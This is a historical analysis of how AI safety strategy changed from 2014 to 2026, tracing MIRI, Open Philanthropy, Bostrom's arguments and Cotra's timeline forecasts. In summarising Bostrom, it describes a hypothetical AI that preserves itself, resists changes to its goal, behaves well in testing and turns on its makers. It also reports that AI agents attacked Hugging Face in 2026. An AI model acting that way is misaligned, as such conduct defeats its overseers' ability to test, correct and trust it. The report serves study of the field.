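# Did events or research change AI safety strategy? The record from 2014 to 2026

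## What counts as a strategy update and how its cause can be identified

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Charities, university institutes, government bodies and teams inside AI companies work on it. AI safety strategy is the set of choices they make about which risks to work on, which methods to use, what money and people to commit, and what schedule to expect. These choices have changed several times since 2014. For example, one institute that had spent years on technical research moved its main effort to politics and public communication.

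People in the field disagree about why AI safety strategy changes, and the answer affects how funders should spend their money. If studies and arguments cause the changes, then paying people to read, argue and forecast for another year should lead to better plans. If plans change mostly because of events such as a product launch or a donor's bankruptcy, another year of study may do little to improve them, and a funder might do better to hold the money until the next event. Or study may produce the plans while events determine when anyone acts on them, in which case the value of the study depends on what happens afterwards.

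### The people and organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is one of the oldest organisations in the field. MIRI says in its 2024 *Mission and Strategy Update* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption after looking into the problem, and around 2003 the institute turned to what the field now calls alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to have.

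Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of AI safety work for most of the years since 2014. According to *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving* (GiveWell, 2017), it began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its announcement, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), it has funded AI safety since 2015 and has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion across all causes.

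Much of the argument about strategy takes place on two public websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong belongs to the rationality community, which MIRI set out to build between about 2006 and 2012. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Posts on both sites are dated, so they help show who thought what and when. For example, the EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* page lists posts from 2017 to September 2026 on how present actions may influence humanity's long-term future. It credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with pioneering the subject, which was a core concern of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

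Policy institutes write for governments and AI companies. The best known in this field, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), grew out of the same Oxford institute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also employ safety researchers. These researchers can work with new models before the public does, and their employers care what they tell journalists.

### Updates, research and shocks

Convergence Analysis' *Four components of strategy research* defines a strategy as a coordinated and sequenced combination of specific interventions aimed at a high-level goal. A strategy update is a change in that combination that shows in budgets, staffing, public positions or stated plans. A researcher who privately comes to expect advanced AI ten years sooner has changed a belief. This becomes a strategy update when the researcher's institute hires different people because of it or announces the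 new date as the basis of its plans. MIRI's move into politics clearly qualifies. A member of its communications staff, commenting on a forum post by the user Roko, said that in late 2024 MIRI had a new Technical Governance Team, a new communications team, some work in Washington, and much less alignment research than before.

Desk research means reading, arguing, modelling and forecasting, without new experiments on AI systems. One large example is Open Philanthropy's set of reports on when transformative AI (AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution) might arrive. The reports total about 355,000 words, according to the 2022 forum post *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*. Desk research can include both strategy research and informing research. *A case for strategy research* (Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, 2019) defines strategy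 research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal" and distinguishes it from informing research, which studies what the world is like.

An empirical study, such as a test of what a model can do or an opinion survey, produces new measurements of AI systems or people. A shock is an event that the people making strategy did not produce as research, such as a product release, a bankruptcy or an election.

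Model releases are hard to classify as either events or research. Inside the company, a new model is the result of years of experiments, but to a grant-maker who reads about it in the news, it is an event. Both descriptions are correct, so a rule is needed for classifying releases, and the choice of rule could easily decide the report's conclusion in advance. If every release counted as research, then research would drive nearly every update by definition, since almost all AI news can be traced back to a laboratory.

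The sensible rule is to classify a model release by who is updating. A release is a shock to everyone who had no part in making the model. Any later measurement of the model is an empirical study, whoever does it. A paper that predicted the model's abilities beforehand is an empirical study if it rests on new experiments and desk research if it does not. The same model can therefore be a research result for its maker's safety team and a shock for MIRI, whose leadership wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "were more impressive than some of us expected". The rule also fits the practical question, because a philanthropist can do little to hasten or delay a product launch by funding a report on AI strategy.

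What people learn by acting is harder to classify. Rozendal and colleagues point out that it is difficult to judge how receptive policymakers are without approaching them. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and MIRI reports that the reasonable reception surprised its staff. Nobody ran the article as a study, so under the definition its reception counts as a shock, though one that MIRI provoked. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies how to communicate these risks, mentioned under MIRI's update that his group had measured the article's effectiveness, which was an empirical study of much the same thing.

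### Four questions about each change

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events that have no control group. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of hypotheses, usually with close attention to the order of events. For changes in AI safety strategy, the method amounts to asking four questions.

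1. Did the change follow the event or precede it?
2. What reasons did the actors give?
3. Had anyone already published the argument?
4. Would the change have come anyway, and when?

Timing can help show how large an effect an event could have had. *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* (Blatter, 2012) discusses Henry Brady's study of the 2000 US presidential election, in which television networks declared Al Gore the winner in Florida while people in the state's Panhandle still had ten minutes to vote. A statistical analysis implied that George W. Bush lost 10,000 votes because of the early call. Brady noted that the call could not have influenced anyone who had already voted, which left 4,200 people. He then estimated how many of them would have heard the news and acted on it, and concluded that Bush lost between 28 and 224 votes.

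In Collier's vocabulary, the question about timing is a hoop test, which can eliminate a hypothesis but can't confirm it. Finding a smoking gun confirms a hypothesis, while not finding one weakens it only a little. A straw in the wind neither confirms nor eliminates a hypothesis. Doubly decisive evidence confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others, but it almost never appears in the history of AI safety. A board minute reading "we are doubling this budget because of last month's launch" would come close to a smoking gun, whereas a press release that mentions the launch in its opening paragraph is a straw in the wind. Collier warns against treating the categories as rigid, since the same evidence can fall under different ones depending on what the investigator already knows.

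The timing of an update can be hard to interpret for two reasons. First, updates take time and so have several dates. MIRI, for example, changed course in 2023, explained the change publicly in 2024, and spent much of 2024 reorganising its staff. The date of the decision is the one that matters, but outsiders often cannot see it. Second, as Blatter observes, an actor who expects an event may respond before it happens, so the apparent cause comes after its effect. He sees no deep puzzle here, because something earlier must have set off the expectation. What set it off matters a good deal for AI strategy. If a fund reorganises six months before a powerful model appears, the cause may be a forecast its staff had read or a prototype that a friend at the company had shown them.

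Blatter calls explicit statements of why people acted "confessions". They can reveal how an actor saw the situation and what the actor hoped to achieve, which dates alone never do. They also have serious weaknesses, which are discussed separately below.

If an idea was published before an event, the event did not supply it, but the people who later adopted the idea may not have read the earlier publication. The field also publishes so much that almost any idea has a precedent, so an earlier publication should count only if it proposed the same measure for roughly the same reasons. A 2015 call for governments to "pay attention to AI" would not help explain a particular licensing law.

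Answering the last question requires a date as well as a yes or no. An event that brought a change forward by three months did much less than one that brought it forward by five years, even if both got the same news coverage. In December 2020, MIRI's then director, Nate Soares, wrote that the institute's 2017 research push had "largely failed" and that it was searching for other plans. MIRI was therefore nearly certain to change course whatever happened in the outside world, but its new direction was still open. By MIRI's own account, the public reaction of 2023 made politics look less hopeless than before, so without that reaction it might not have turned to politics when it did.

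### Trigger and content

The trigger of an update is what made it happen when it did, and its content is what the new plan says. The two can have different sources, but people often conflate them when arguing about whether events or research changed AI safety strategy.

Suppose a foundation spends $4 million a year on policy work. In March a company launches a product that surprises everyone, and in June the foundation's board doubles the budget to $8 million. The new money goes to a proposal for licensing the largest AI systems, which a think tank researcher had written three years earlier and the board's staff had read and filed away. The launch prompted the board to act, and desk research supplied the policy it funded. The proposal would have stayed in the file without the launch. If there had been no proposal, the board would have had an extra $4 million and no plan for it, and would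 have either funded whatever applicants had ready or commissioned a study and perhaps acted too late.

If the staff had already put the increase on the agenda for the following January, the launch's contribution would be to bring the spending forward by seven months. That may matter a great deal if a legislature is writing a law that autumn, but hardly at all otherwise.

An event can also create demand for a new strategy without indicating what that strategy should be. On 25 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the attack had thrown open the Overton window, the range of views that people can voice without seeming absurd. He expected the window to close again, as it had after ChatGPT, and asked readers how to use the opportunity. *How the AI safety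 community can counter safety washing*, a forum post about companies' cheap gestures towards safety, had recommended preparing plans and capacity for such a moment, most plausibly an AI disaster. That advice is hard to follow because planners have to guess what kind of event will create the demand for their plan.

### Where the evidence is weak

Most of what outsiders know about motives comes from accounts the actors wrote afterwards. Blatter notes that people in interviews often present a half-considered decision as the pursuit of a goal, and that statements made during a political process often serve to strengthen the speaker's position. Both can happen without anyone lying. Coefficient Giving's remark that it started on AI safety "seven years before ChatGPT" comes from an announcement that also invites donors of more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. Grant records can confirm the date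 but not whether the decision seemed as farsighted in 2015 as it did ten years later.

Later summaries of an update also lose detail. MIRI's strategy update gives several reasons for the change of course, including the new models. When MIRI restarted its newsletter, it summarized the change as two shifts in belief: it had less hope of solving alignment in time and relatively more hope that governments would agree to stop. Someone who read only that summary would think the change came from reflection. MIRI's staff also did not all agree. A note in the update records the dissent of one staff member, who thought that research remained the institute's greater strength in the medium and long term, and that influencing company decision-makers was more promising in the short run than hoping for regulation.

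Statements by company staff need the most care. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a Google DeepMind researcher explained that company communications departments often require the right to edit podcasts, and that employees who cause trouble lose permission to appear. He advised audiences to assume that anyone speaking in public for a large company "will not be fully speaking their mind". Someone who works on capabilities at Anthropic also commented that a worldwide moratorium on AI progress would be much better than the status quo, and that saying such things inside the company had few negative consequences. So the constraint varies between employers, and silence is poor evidence of what a safety team believes.

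Causes are also hard to separate when they occur close together. MIRI's account of 2023 includes the new models, the response to Yudkowsky's February interview and March article, public warnings from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of three leading AI companies. These all came within a few months, on top of a loss of hope in technical work, so their dates can't show which mattered most. They may not even be rival explanations. Collier's 2019 addendum to his article discusses Sherry Zaks's point that competing explanations sometimes coincide or contain one another, and here the public may have listened to the warnings because it had just tried the products. People who followed the change of mood in Washington still disagree over whether the systems' visible abilities or the people who spoke out about them caused it.

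Unpublished discussion also distorts the public record by making shocks seem more important than they were. For years, a fair amount of AI strategy work at places like the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI circulated in private Google documents. Some of it was published late, and some was held back because its writers feared that publication would do harm. An argument that circulated privately one year and was published after a famous product launch the next looks like a result of the launch. Insiders may say in hindsight that they "had already worked this out", but that claim flatters research, and outsiders can seldom check it without the original document and its date.

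## 2014–2019: books, arguments and the first large funders

If arguments ever drove AI safety strategy, they probably did so between 2014 and 2019. AI systems could label photographs and play board games, but the public had no chatbot to try. Some people in the field also think that no major strategic insight has appeared since 2015. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is an obvious possible cause of changes in strategy, and one funder wrote a detailed account of what had changed his mind.

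### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom wrote about AI that far exceeds humans at almost every kind of thinking. He argued that an AI about as capable as its designers could take over the work of improving itself, and that each improvement would make the next one easier. This feedback, which he called an intelligence explosion, might take the system from human level to far beyond it within months or even days. The first project to get there could then be far enough ahead of its rivals to dominate the world, a position Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage.

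What happened next would depend on the AI's goals, and Bostrom saw no reason to expect good ones, because a very intelligent system can in principle have almost any goal. In his best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips has reason to keep itself running, prevent anyone from changing its goal, and acquire resources, since each would help it make more paper clips. It would also have reason to behave well while it was weak, and could turn on its makers once they could no longer stop it, so good behaviour in testing would be poor evidence of safety.

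So people have to work out how to control such a system before anyone builds the first one. The book's summary gives a reason for some hope, which is that "we get to make the first move". Bostrom closed by asking for more analysis of which actions would help, and for more donors and capable people who took the problem seriously.

### Puerto Rico, Musk's money and OpenAI

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, held a conference on AI in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists three founders of DeepMind among the organisers, along with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky sat on its panel. An open letter after the conference called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial.

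Within two weeks, Musk promised the institute $10 million for such research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He had publicly recommended Bostrom's book the previous August, so he probably already believed AI was dangerous before the letter appeared. The letter may have persuaded him that serious researchers would use the money.

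Some of the money went to a strategic research centre under Bostrom's direction, for which the grant list in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* recommends $1.5 million. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, he said that the centre would study AI's long-term impacts, the strategic implications of systems that exceed human abilities, and the policy responses to them. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) linked his institute's growth to the book's success. The book had thus led, through a conference, to funding for more desk research.

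The connection between the book and OpenAI is looser. Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who became the laboratory's research director, had both attended the Puerto Rico conference, so they had heard the arguments, but their attendance doesn't show what they concluded. Altman's reasoning is clearer from an email he sent Musk in May 2015, which came out years later in their court case. He doubted that anyone could stop the development of AI, and he thought it would be good for someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to develop it first. Bostrom shared the worry about AI, but he did not recommend founding another laboratory, and he thought that races between AI projects made disaster more likely.

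### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy, first heard MIRI's case in 2007. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he explains that he could follow its basic logic but noticed that almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed it. He concluded that the experts probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. By 2012 he thought he had found one: advanced AI might work as a tool, much as a map application suggests a route without driving the car, rather than as an agent with goals of its own.

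His confidence had begun to weaken before Bostrom's book came out. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in machine learning. His impression was that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular rebuttal. Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation in January 2014. That June he wrote that his best guess was that people were neglecting work that might help. If so, he hoped to make AI risk a priority.

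Karnofsky calls the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it the "most dramatic update". The reaction seems to have influenced him more than the book did. He had skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, and he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead, Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not convince him, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his own tool argument. He had expected experts to have an unstated rebuttal, but they did not produce one even after the book became a bestseller and gave them good reason to.

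Open Philanthropy paused its investigation to wait for the Puerto Rico conference and sent two people to it. In a March 2015 progress update, it called the conference "a major update" and cited the open letter as evidence that a wide variety of experts saw real risks. The progress update matters because Karnofsky wrote his longer account more than a year later, when he could have tidied up the story. The change was limited at first. In the progress update, biosecurity remained the top priority, and AI shared second place with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and some issues that cut across several risks. Open Philanthropy was also unsure how many good opportunities Musk's $10 million would leave for other donors.

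Open Philanthropy's commitment grew over the next eighteen months. It gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's research programme, according to its own 2017 review of the programme, and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would commit more to AI that year than to any other cause, mostly in senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. According to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, it had given about $7.5 million to the cause by that September, including $5.5 million for Russell's new research centre.

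### The estimate of at least 10 per cent

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He wrote that without that estimate, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

He first looked at surveys of experts. In the one he found most useful, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He gave these answers little weight because the respondents seemed to have answered without much thought. He also learned little from trends in computing power, since computers might already have matched the processing power of a human brain without being able to do what a brain does.

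Karnofsky relied more on Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three early-career AI researchers who were friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. Amodei and Steinhardt had been advising him since at least 2013. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that they joined him that year at a meeting about MIRI's strategy. In 2016 the three friends and three other researchers were compiling a list of "core open problems", meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do and AI could not. A longer and more varied list would have lowered Karnofsky's estimate, but many of the problems looked as if they might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Combining the researchers' own guesses gave a probability of at least 10%.

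The method was desk research, but much of the material came from recent experiments. The research was also hard to check because the list was unpublished. Karnofsky conceded that his advisers were not a representative sample and that he could not expect to convince outsiders. Amodei and Olah, who later helped to found Anthropic, understood deep learning very well but may also have been more inclined than most researchers to believe in it. Karnofsky had raised a similar concern that respondents to the surveys might be unusually enthusiastic about the technology. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the estimate "felt very bold at the time" and rested partly on the rate of progress in those years.

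### Deep learning and AlphaGo

That progress was fast. Deep learning trains large layered networks on data, so programmers don't have to write out the rules. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. DeepMind had also built a system that learned to play many Atari games about as well as people, without adjustments for each game.

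These results weakened Karnofsky's tool argument. DeepMind's Atari player learned by trial and error to earn a reward, a method called reinforcement learning that seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning also produced systems that were very hard to inspect, whereas he had assumed people would generally be able to see how an AI reached its answers. Still, he listed all this among the lesser reasons he changed his mind, below the reception of the book and the conference.

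AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Karnofsky included it in his list of recent advances, but called it "debatable" whether it should have surprised anyone, given the investment and hardware behind it. The match came too late to have caused the main changes. Open Philanthropy had named AI risk a priority cause a year earlier, Karnofsky had revised his timelines during 2015, and OpenAI already existed. The match could have contributed to the May 2016 decision to commit more senior staff, but the reasons Karnofsky gave were the importance of the problem, the shortage of people working on it and the prospect of useful research.

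MIRI's 2017 research push is a possible exception, since it began the year after the match. MIRI calls the new work "engineering-heavy" but gives no reason for the move, so the timing is at most weak evidence that the match prompted it.

Later in 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games. Yudkowsky took it as support for his view that AI could improve very quickly. The economist Robin Hanson, who had argued the opposite since their public debate in 2008, replied that mastering one game is little evidence of general ability. Neither man changed his view, so the result is unlikely to have helped strategists decide what to plan for. AlphaGo may well have drawn individuals into the field, but such career choices rarely show in an institute's stated plans.

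### From sudden takeover to gradual and varied risks

Between 2016 and 2019, the arguments for working on AI risk came to depend less on a single system suddenly taking over, a scenario people had debated from the start. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to a LessWrong reading group, three months after the book *Superintelligence* appeared. The post drew 60 comments, including one from Paul Christiano, who later became the best-known advocate of the gradual view.

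Open Philanthropy had already broadened the case by 2016. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI could include a system that excelled only at science or surveillance. He divided the dangers into misuse, accidents and wider effects such as job losses, and his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Dewey, who by then ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, gave equal prominence to two problems: how powerful actors would respond to advanced AI, and whether the systems would reliably do what people wanted.

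Christiano set out the gradual view in two essays. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) he argued that AI would probably transform the economy over several years, with world output doubling in four years before it ever doubled in one. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) he described two routes to disaster, neither of which requires one project to leap ahead of the rest. In the first, people hand more and more decisions to systems trained to hit measurable targets, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and gradually lose the ability to correct course when those targets diverge from what they want. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence, and many of them fail at the same time during a crisis.

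In a 2018 talk, *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?*, the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel said that the case for prioritising AI had received too little scrutiny given how much people relied on it. Tom Adamczewski's *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk* (2019) observed that Bostrom's older argument combined two claims, that AI would be misaligned and that its abilities would jump suddenly. Some later writers dropped the claim about a sudden jump, and others described dangers that involved neither a jump nor misalignment. Adamczewski also found it unclear which of these arguments motivated the people working on the problem.

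Criticism probably did more than machine learning progress to weaken the sudden-takeover scenario, since Hanson had made the central objection years before deep learning took off. Progress did more to shape the scenario that replaced it. The systems in Christiano's scenario, which are trained on measurable targets, are recognisably machine learning systems, and he had been working on how to align such systems before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Some of the shift may have come from newcomers bringing their own reasons for joining a growing field, rather than from anyone changing their mind.

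### Trigger and content

The content of Open Philanthropy's new plan came from arguments. The plan funded technical research, analysis of strategy and policy, and a larger pool of researchers, which is close to what Bostrom had requested. The trigger for the plan is harder to classify. Karnofsky had known the main argument since 2007 and stayed unconvinced until he saw how experts responded to it, first in reviews of a book and then at a conference. Like the reception of Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, the experts' response was a shock that people worried about AI had provoked themselves. They had written the book and organised the conference.

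Karnofsky would probably have changed his mind without the book and the conference. He was already leaning that way in his June 2014 note, and Open Philanthropy was interviewing AI researchers. The book and the conference may have changed his mind a year or two sooner, though that is a guess. It is difficult even to guess about Musk, because he left no comparable record of his reasoning.

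## 2020–2022: GPT-3, scaling research and the timeline reports

At the start of 2020, Open Philanthropy still based its case for hurrying on Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Over the next three years, researchers measured how language models improve as they grow, and Open Philanthropy's staff used such measurements to write long forecasts. GPT-3, a language model that startled many people, came out during this work, so either the research or the model could explain why people came to expect advanced AI sooner.

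### Scaling laws and GPT-3

A language model learns by predicting the next word. Researchers score it by its loss, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that loss falls along smooth curves called power laws. Ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) lower the loss by about 16%, provided nothing else is in short supply. Ten times as much data lowers it by about 20%, and ten times as much computation, used in the best way, by about 11%. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

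A laboratory could therefore train a few small models, extend the curve, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. But nobody could tell from the loss alone whether the larger model could translate or write code.

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and opened it to selected users in June. Its design was broadly similar to that of GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced in February 2019, but it had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. Training took about 3 × 10²³ floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP). Given a few examples of a task in its prompt, GPT-3 could often continue the pattern without further training. This let people who didn't read research on loss curves see what a larger model could do.

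Well before 2020, some people close to the field expected scaling to work. One of them recalls that in 2017 a couple of leading machine learning researchers in AI safety began to argue for timelines of about five years, based mainly on scale. The same person recalls that AlphaGo and its successor had also alarmed people, so those programs may have changed private expectations more than published plans suggest. Also in 2017, eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute drew curves showing when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. The organiser consulted the curves before reporting these dates, so they are better evidence than most recollections, but eight colleagues at one institute are a small and unusual sample.

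Work on the best-known forecast of the period also began too early for the scaling laws or GPT-3 to have prompted it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked on it mainly between May 2019 and July 2020, according to her later post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). She started three months after GPT-2's release and had done most of the work a month after GPT-3's. The scaling laws appeared about halfway through, and she used them in the forecast to estimate how much data a large model would need.

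GPT-3 probably did more than the scaling paper to change the views of people outside the laboratories. The two effects are hard to separate, though, because few of those people recorded forecasts before the paper appeared in January 2020, between the paper and GPT-3, and after GPT-3. Their later memories are a poor substitute for such records because scaling soon stopped seeming surprising. *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, on Gwern Branwen's website, parodies the later attitude that getting better results from bigger models was "boringly obvious" and that nobody could ever have doubted it.

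### The biological anchors report

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), Cotra tried to replace guesses about AI timelines with a calculation. When she posted the report on LessWrong in September 2020, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread the key graphs widely, since the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

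She defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that the world economy would then double every two and a half years, instead of about every 25. The report estimates when someone could first afford to train such software, which could be some years before anyone did.

The calculation starts with how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using 2020 methods. Cotra's main approach was to estimate how much computation a human brain performs, assume the model would be of similar size, and use the scaling laws to work out how much data it would need. She assumed that the data needed grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, so doubling the model's size requires about 1.7 times as much data and roughly 3.5 times as much computation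 in total.

She also accounted for the effective horizon length, her term for how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. Predicting the next word gives feedback after about a second, whereas a long project might give none for weeks. With a longer horizon, each piece of training data takes more compute. Cotra therefore used short, medium and long versions of the brain-sized model, and added three other biological comparisons, or anchors. The table gives her figures as a commenter quoted them under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025).

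| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training computation with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Time for better algorithms to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles what one human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
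| Medium horizon | A brain-sized model with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized model with very slow feedback | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| Evolution | Training resembles what all animal brains computed over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

Even the lowest anchor is about 30,000 times the computation used to train GPT-3. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. Better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, at the rates in the table and up to a limit. The amount of computation a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, from 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. Companies would also spend more, with the largest training runs costing around $1 billion by 2025.

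At 2020 prices, the short-horizon model would have cost $100 trillion to train, more than the world produced that year. If prices kept falling at Cotra's rate, the same training run would cost about $24 billion in 2050. Better algorithms would reduce the cost further, so a large company or a government could afford the run. The long-horizon model needs ten million times as much computation, so its projected date is much later.

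Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them into a probability for each year. She put an 80% chance on scaling up 2020 methods working at all. The result was about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She reported the chance for 2036 to check Karnofsky's 2016 claim, which covered the 20 years to 2036.

After more than a year's work, the report supported an estimate that Open Philanthropy had already been acting on for four years. Outsiders could now inspect the reasoning and change the inputs, which they could not do with Karnofsky's unpublished list of open problems. But a funder that had accepted his 10% estimate had little reason to change its budget when it learned the figure was nearer 15%.

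The framework also influenced people who rejected the dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and compared it to a proper climate model. But he thought Cotra had greatly overestimated the computation required, and he recalls getting a median of around 2030 when he put his own values into her spreadsheet. Yudkowsky objected that a method that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills in the numbers only makes an intuition look rigorous. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, so this desk research did influence him, even though he rejected Cotra's headline figure.

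### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

In August 2022, four months before ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She said the post catalogued gradual changes and that no especially sharp change of view had prompted it. Her reasons for shorter timelines are listed below in her rough order of importance, followed by two reasons she gave for longer ones.

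| Reason | What changed | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bar for transformative AI | Automating most AI research might be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science | New argument | Shorter |
| Less need to learn new skills quickly | Systems could speed up AI research without learning as efficiently as people do | New argument | Shorter |
| Scaled-up language models as a separate anchor | Cotra gave explicit weight to a possibility she had noticed earlier | New argument | Shorter |
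| Feedback from investment and automation | Profits and AI tools could speed up research beyond the historical trend | New argument | Shorter |
| Deep learning kept scaling | Two years passed without a major failure | New observation | Shorter |
| Surprisingly fast progress | Results on some benchmarks beat forecasters' predictions | New observation | Shorter |
| Computation cheaper than assumed | The starting figure for 2020 was nearly ten times too low | New observation, correcting an old input | Shorter |
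| More data needed | DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that data should grow in proportion to model size | New observation | Longer |
| Slow commercial use | Language models had produced fewer valuable applications than Cotra expected | New observation | Longer |

By her own ranking, the four most important reasons were arguments. She ranked the lower bar first. She wrote that if people would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, they would need only one year if they first obtained AI systems that made AI research ten times faster. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them. She had changed her mind about whether the first transformative systems would need to learn new skills, though she said she had seen little evidence over the two years that training this ability would take less compute than she had thought.

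The main objection to the lower bar was that computing power limits AI research more than labour does. The commenter who raised it wrote that on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks where progress had beaten expectations, researchers had combined fairly simple and mostly familiar techniques with enormous amounts of computation. If he was right, a laboratory with many AI programmers would still have to wait for its experiments to run.

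Another commenter found it strange that the Chinchilla result could lengthen anyone's timelines, since DeepMind had discovered a more efficient way to train models. It can do so because Cotra's method sets the size of the model by comparison with the brain and then estimates how much data that model needs. Someone who starts from a level of performance and looks for the way to reach it with the least compute would shorten their timelines. So even a clear experimental result can move forecasts in either direction, depending on the argument people use it in.

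The table may overstate the role of argument, because arguments and observations influence each other. AI that automates AI research was easier to imagine in 2022 than in 2019 because models could by then write some code. In her replies, Cotra said coding models were already helping researchers a little and that she expected them to do more. She also calculated that what she had learned was about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, but that figure combines observations with what she called "logical updates".

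She also acknowledged social pressure to shorten her timelines. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her timelines were too long and hardly any that they were too short. But a large revision would have made her earlier work look worse, which gave her a reason to change her estimates slowly. Neither she nor her readers could say how to correct for these influences.

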